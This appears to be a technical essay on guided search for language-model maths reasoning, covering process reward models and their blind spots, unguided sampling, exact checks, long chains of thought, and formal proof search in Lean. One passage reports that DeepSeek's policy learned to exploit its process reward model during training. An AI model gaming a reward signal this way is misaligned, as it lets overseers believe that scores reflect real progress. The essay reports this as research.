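Song and colleagues prove that ordinary selection can lose accuracy in proportion to the number of steps, while their method's loss grows only about as fast as the square root of that number. But the proof assumes that a step's average score over many passes equals its true value, which rules out errors that every pass repeats. In the version they analyse, every candidate gets the same bonus for uncertainty, so the bonus can't change the ranking and the benefit comes from averaging.

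The practical results are more encouraging because, with equal computation, the method was consistently more accurate on MATH-500 than best-of-N, beam search and other tree searches. Writing one step took as long as about 18 scoring passes, so seven passes, where accuracy levelled off, took about 40% as long as writing the step.

A PRM can also learn to estimate its own reliability. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the number of successful rollouts to train a PRM to predict both a success rate and how concentrated that estimate is. If the completer almost never reaches a correct answer from a step, such a model can give the step a low score with high confidence, even if the step is sound.

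Calibration, which adjusts scores to match real success rates, has a similar limit. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that PRMs consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker policies and harder problems, and that calibration centred the errors near zero. But a calibrated PRM could still underrate the identity and overrate the quadratic by the same amount, because those errors average to zero.

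### Keeping some samples unguided

A simple protection against a bad guide is to use part of the search budget for unguided sampling. The combined coverage is then at least that of the unguided samples alone.

Suppose one guided run uses as much compute as eight independent samples, and there is enough compute for 64 samples in total. On 80% of problems, each guided run succeeds 70% of the time. On the other 20%, the verifier always discards the valid path. An independent sample succeeds 1% of the time on every problem.

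| Guided runs | Unguided samples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 6 | 16 | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 85% |
| 2 | 48 | 83% |
| 0 | 64 | 47% |

After a few guided runs, another one adds almost nothing, because the remaining failures are mostly blind spots. The best split depends on the rates, which are invented here, so a developer would have to measure the real ones on problems with known answers. The GSM8K results don't test a mixture directly, but they suggest that one could help in practice, since guided search did better with one solution and repeated sampling did better with 16.

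These figures measure coverage, so the benefit can disappear if the same verifier chooses the final answer.

### Exact checks in place of learned scores

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where unit tests or numerical checkers can verify the final result. A program can sometimes check the intermediate steps too. In the cubing example, it could calculate that (5 + √5)³ is about 378.9, which matches 200 + 80√5 but not the shorter 125 + 5√5 (about 136.2). This check would reject all six wrong candidates and keep both correct ones, regardless of how short or familiar each candidate looked. Formal proof checkers apply the same idea to whole proofs.

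A correct step may still not lead to a solution, so an exact check can't replace an estimate of future success. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with English sentences that must not contain the letter "e". A program can check perfectly whether a partial sentence follows this rule, but one that does may still be hard to finish well. The usual method forbids any token that breaks the rule and never backtracks. A language model judge rated VGB's sentences as more coherent, even though VGB used the same exact check and only a rough estimate of the chance of finishing.

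A sensible approach is to use the exact check to reject false steps and the learned score only to decide how much effort each remaining path gets. The checks usually take little compute compared with writing a step.

### Which remedies reach shared errors?

The table separates errors that recur because the policy omits a step from those that recur because the verifier underrates it.

| Change to the search | Can it recover a step the policy never proposes? | Can it recover a path the verifier always underrates? |
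|---|---|---|
| Root noise or Gumbel sampling | Only if a program can list the steps | No |
| Different prompt or second policy | Yes, if it favours other methods | No |
| Particle filtering | No | Sometimes, if the error is small |
| Backtracking with an exact final check | No | Yes, but large errors make it very slow |
| Uncertainty-aware selection | No | Only if the score is also uncertain |
| Unguided samples | No | Yes, if the policy can finish the path |
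| Exact step checks | No | Yes, for steps a program can check |

Drawing the unguided samples from a second policy would address both columns, because its steps wouldn't have to pass the first policy's verifier. The second policy would still have to be good enough at the missing method to finish the solution without guidance.

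## Do long chains of thought and formal proof search have the same blind spots?

Long chains of thought and formal proof search each avoid some errors of tree search with learned scores, but in both, the policy can still fail to generate a step that the solution needs. In beam search and MCTS, a separate program builds a tree of steps, and a learned score usually decides which ones to pursue. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 instead tries, checks and abandons approaches within one long text, called a chain of thought, so it can repair a wrong step later. In formal proof search, an exact checker tests every step, so a wrong proof should never pass.

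### Repairing a mistake in the same text

In a long chain on the cubes problem, the model might set up the quadratic, expand the cubes wrongly and get 250. It then writes "Wait, let me check", calculates the roots as about 7.24 and 2.76, and finds that their cubes sum to about 400. It can go back and correct the expansion, or drop the quadratic and try the identity. No program has pruned anything, and the failed attempt stays in the text.

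On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% in a single attempt, with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rarely backtracks, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting didn't close the gap on AIME 2024, where a majority vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 9.3% to 13.4%, while a single chain from DeepSeek-R1 was right 79.8% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the difference to the model's ability to correct itself, although the two models' training differed in many other ways.

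According to the same report, long chains sometimes get trapped in wrong reasoning. At least one of 64 chains was right on 90.0% of the AIME problems, or 27 of 30. If the same 64 chains produced both figures, the three problems that no chain solved account for about half of the failures of single chains. The other half came from problems that only some chains solved, and more samples can fix those failures. The three unsolved problems may have needed a step that the policy almost never writes, or they may have been too hard.

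### What a step score means when errors can be repaired

Suppose a chain has just wrongly expanded (5 + √5)³ as 125 + 5√5. A process reward model (PRM) that scores each step's correctness should give this step a score near 0. But if the language model fixes the mistake and reaches the right answer 70% of the time, a value model should give the chain about 0.7. A beam search that prunes by correctness would drop this chain even though it usually succeeds. PRM training data often stops at the first error in a wrong solution, so it contains few examples of recovery.

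The idea of a valid path also becomes less useful. Almost any unfinished chain can still reach the right answer because the model can start over, so the useful quantity is the chain's chance of succeeding before it runs out of tokens. Pruning is also less final, because a surviving chain that began with the quadratic can still switch to the identity.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that beam search over long chains of thought did not consistently beat methods that use no PRM. They attribute this to the expected quality of the steps, which either rises to a peak and then falls as the search goes deeper, or falls from the start. They propose stopping the search near the peak, which they detect from how many standard deviations a step's score lies from the average of nearby scores. On several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes, stopping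 early beat both ordinary beam search and the methods without a PRM.

The stopping rule still depends on the PRM. If the PRM gives low scores to an unfamiliar approach, the search could stop just as the model starts using it.

A value model may suit long chains better. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces. It can score the text after any token, so the text doesn't have to be divided into steps. Using its scores to choose among blocks of text improved the results of DeepSeek's models. This fits the argument that a search over long chains should predict success rather than judge each step, but the two studies differ in more than the type of scorer.

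DeepSeek had three problems with PRMs. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, reliable step labels were hard to get at scale, and the policy learned to exploit the PRM during training, so the PRM would have needed retraining. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but gave them up because the benefit was small compared with the extra computation during reinforcement learning.

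*DeepSeek-R1* reports that limiting how far each node could be extended in its tree search could leave the search stuck in a local optimum, where every available extension looks worse than the current path even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The paper adds that these failures don't show that the methods can't work. Tree search with a ready-made value model can still improve a model's answers, but the team could not repeatedly improve the model by training it on its own searches.

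### Does a second attempt differ from the first?

Within a chain, the model can see which approaches have already failed, so its next attempt need not be an independent draw from the same policy. Suppose the policy gives the identity a probability of 2%, and every attempt with the quadratic fails. Five independent attempts would include the identity about 10% of the time. If each failure doubled the identity's probability, five attempts within a chain would include it about 51% of the time. If each failure halved it, because the model kept returning to what it had already written, that would fall to about 4%.

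*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. It compared solutions generated independently with solutions generated in sequence, where the model was given either its previous solution or all its earlier ones before answering again. The tests used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families on AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems. Independent sampling did better for the same number of solutions.

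Gu and colleagues then investigated why successive solutions did worse than independent samples. Independent sampling had used a vote or a scorer to choose the final answer, so they applied the same methods to successive solutions. The gap narrowed in some tests but didn't close. It remained, and was sometimes larger, even with a perfect choice among the solutions, which means that successive solutions were less likely to include a correct one. Longer input wasn't the main cause either. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% without it.

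That left a lack of exploration. Models reasoned much less when they could see earlier solutions, and sometimes copied them word for word. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same argument and the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735, in its seventh and eighth solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted an identical program in three of its eight attempts at one problem, although it kept receiving the same error message. The table shows the average similarity between solutions, where 1 means that a language model represents them as vectors pointing in the same direction.

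| Model and task | Independent | Saw the last solution | Saw all earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

These similarities may partly reflect wording, which is a poor guide to whether two solutions use the same approach. The lower coverage is stronger evidence. But the test concerns finished solutions. A model partway through a chain has not yet reached an answer, and may change direction more easily.

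An experiment in *ParaThinker* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It took wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems from a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters, cut them off after 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the model continue each one 16 times. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer, even with plenty of tokens left. Some decline is unsurprising because a longer beginning is more likely to contain the decisive mistake, but a model that reliably repaired its mistakes would show little decline. Larger models may recover more often.

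### Choices that depend on the first word

A model's first word can affect whether it searches within its chain at all. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Responses that began with "Okay" were usually long chains with checks and changes of direction, while those that began with "To" usually went straight to an answer. The models normally answered directly on arithmetic in unusual number bases, and making them start with a word such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%.

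Nguyen and colleagues blame the loss of coverage on training examples that show a successful path but not the reason for choosing it. They tested this with a puzzle in which the solver must choose which of several chains of equations to follow to a target variable, but nothing at the first step shows which chain leads there. As training went on, single-attempt accuracy rose, but coverage over many attempts eventually fell. The model also became as confident in wrong branches as in right ones. Coverage stayed nearly perfect when the example solutions worked backwards from the target, which removes the choice. Adding a short reason for each choice to the examples also prevented the loss.

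Training had not entirely removed the missing approaches. Nguyen and colleagues had two small models start each solution with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. On school-level word problems, this recovered much of the coverage lost in training. It also worked better than raising the temperature, especially with 8 to 32 samples. So a policy may almost never use an approach after its most likely opening but find it easily after another. A search that samples only from the most likely opening may then miss that approach every time. The method can't help if all eight openings lead to the quadratic.

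### When solutions influence each other

Some systems generate several chains of thought and then have the model revise each solution after reading the others. This can spread a good idea or eliminate it. Suppose three of ten solutions use the identity correctly and seven share the same wrong expansion. If revision favours the most common answer, the three correct solutions may be changed to match the wrong one. This has the same effect as pruning, except that the correct solutions are lost because they are outnumbered, not because they received low scores.

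*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) observed this kind of pressure in panels of AI judges that discussed a question after a debate. In panels of three without diverse judges, minority judges changed their answer 25.1% of the time and majority judges 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to switch from a wrong answer to the right one. Diverse panels reversed this pattern and reached a final accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 50.0% for the others. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

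A system can protect a correct minority by weighting each solution by a verifier's score instead of counting them all equally, but only if the verifier doesn't share the policy's error. If the three correct solutions score 0.9 each and the seven wrong ones 0.3 each, the correct answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. If the verifier rates the shared mistake as plausible and gives the wrong solutions 0.6 each, the wrong answer wins by 4.2 to 2.7.

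### What a proof checker rules out

Formal proof search works with theorems and proofs written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them. The search starts with the theorem as its goal. At each step the policy proposes a tactic, a command that either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. A proof by induction, for example, splits the goal into a base case and an inductive step. For each goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but it has to prove every goal that the tactic creates.

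*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system that follows the search method of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. Lean runs each proposed tactic immediately, and the search discards invalid ones. A learned value model, called the critic, estimates how many more steps the longest remaining branch of the proof needs. The program doesn't need the critic to decide whether a proof is correct, so a misleadingly favorable estimate can waste effort but can't make a wrong proof acceptable.

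Two weak points remain outside the search. The software around the checker can contain errors, and Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that the interface they used had accepted. They guard against this by exporting each proof and checking it again as ordinary Lean code. The theorem in Lean may also not mean what its author intended, in which case even a valid proof doesn't solve the original problem.

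Working on each goal separately also makes random misses less likely. Suppose a theorem splits into three goals, and an attempt at each succeeds 20% of the time. A complete proof written in one go succeeds 0.8% of the time, and 16 attempts find one about 12% of the time. If the search can make 16 attempts at each goal separately and keep every success, it proves all three about 92% of the time. But if the policy never proposes the tactic that one goal needs, extra attempts don't help, and the theorem stays unproved even if the search proves the other two goals.

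### Proofs that the search still misses

Lean can check that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. In a representative run of NanoProof, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path. NanoProof now detects and rejects such cycles. It was also able to simplify 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic by removing unnecessary steps.

Here too, repeated samples of the same tactic reduced the number of options at 32% of the nodes, in some cases to one. Kripner and Straka limited how often the same first token could appear among the samples. With only 16 simulations per theorem, this raised the share of validation problems solved by 2.0 percentage points. Like AlphaProof, NanoProof can sample new tactics at nodes it has already expanded, much as in progressive widening.

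The critic can also make the search miss a proof. If it estimates that a goal needs 40 more steps when three would do, the search will spend its effort elsewhere and may find no proof. With any exact final check, a failed search doesn't reveal the cause of the failure, and here the theorem may also be false.

Training may leave such gaps in place. NanoProof trains less on theorems that it proves reliably and on those it has never proved, so that it can focus on problems at the edge of its ability. This uses computation efficiently, but a theorem that remains unproved because it needs a neglected tactic will get fewer attempts.

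### Training on variants of the problem

AlphaProof can change its prior for a particular problem by trying to prove variants of the theorem, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on the proofs that Lean accepts before it returns to the original. This can help when every attempt at the original has failed.

Suppose a proof needs two unusual tactics, each with a prior of 1%, and the rest is easy. Only one attempt in 10,000 includes both tactics, so 300 attempts find the proof about 3% of the time. Now suppose one variant of the theorem needs only the first tactic and another needs only the second. With 300 attempts at each variant, the system has a 95% chance of proving it. If training on these proofs raises both priors to 20%, one attempt in 25 at the original theorem includes both tactics, and 300 attempts almost certainly succeed.

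Lean checks every proof, so the system never trains on an invalid one. But training on variants can teach the missing idea only if some of their proofs use it. If ordinary methods can prove all the variants, training will make those methods more likely and the missing tactic rarer. So the choice of variants can also have a blind spot.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems needed several days. They solved neither combinatorics problem. The result shows that the method can find difficult proofs, but not how many of those proofs depended on the training with variants.

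### How strong are current provers?

AI has become much better at mathematics since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Aristotle, which combines MCTS with informal reasoning, reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, starting from a human-prepared plan for dimension 8 and from the original paper for dimension 24. By late 2026, AI was solving research problems that had been open for decades.

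Most measurements of guided search come from far smaller models, often with 1 to 8 billion parameters. NanoProof is also deliberately small, and used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. The table uses figures from Kripner and Straka to compare it with stronger systems on MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate problems. The systems had different search budgets.

| System | Method | Problems solved |
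|---|---|---|
| NanoProof, 16 attempts | Tree search with separate goals | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Best-first search, goals kept together | 86.1% |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Best-first search with a plan | 95.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 attempts | Language model writes whole proofs | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | Language model writes proofs, with heavy use of Lean's feedback | 99.6% |

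A large language model, rather than a classical tree search, achieved the strongest result. But these systems also differ in size and training, and Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which approach would perform better with equal computation.

Seed-Prover solves all but 0.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, so we can learn almost nothing from that benchmark about what the prover misses. A better test would be to insert steps from known formal proofs of harder theorems into its search. Lean would confirm that every step is correct, so the tester wouldn't need rollouts to find out whether the search had abandoned a valid path.
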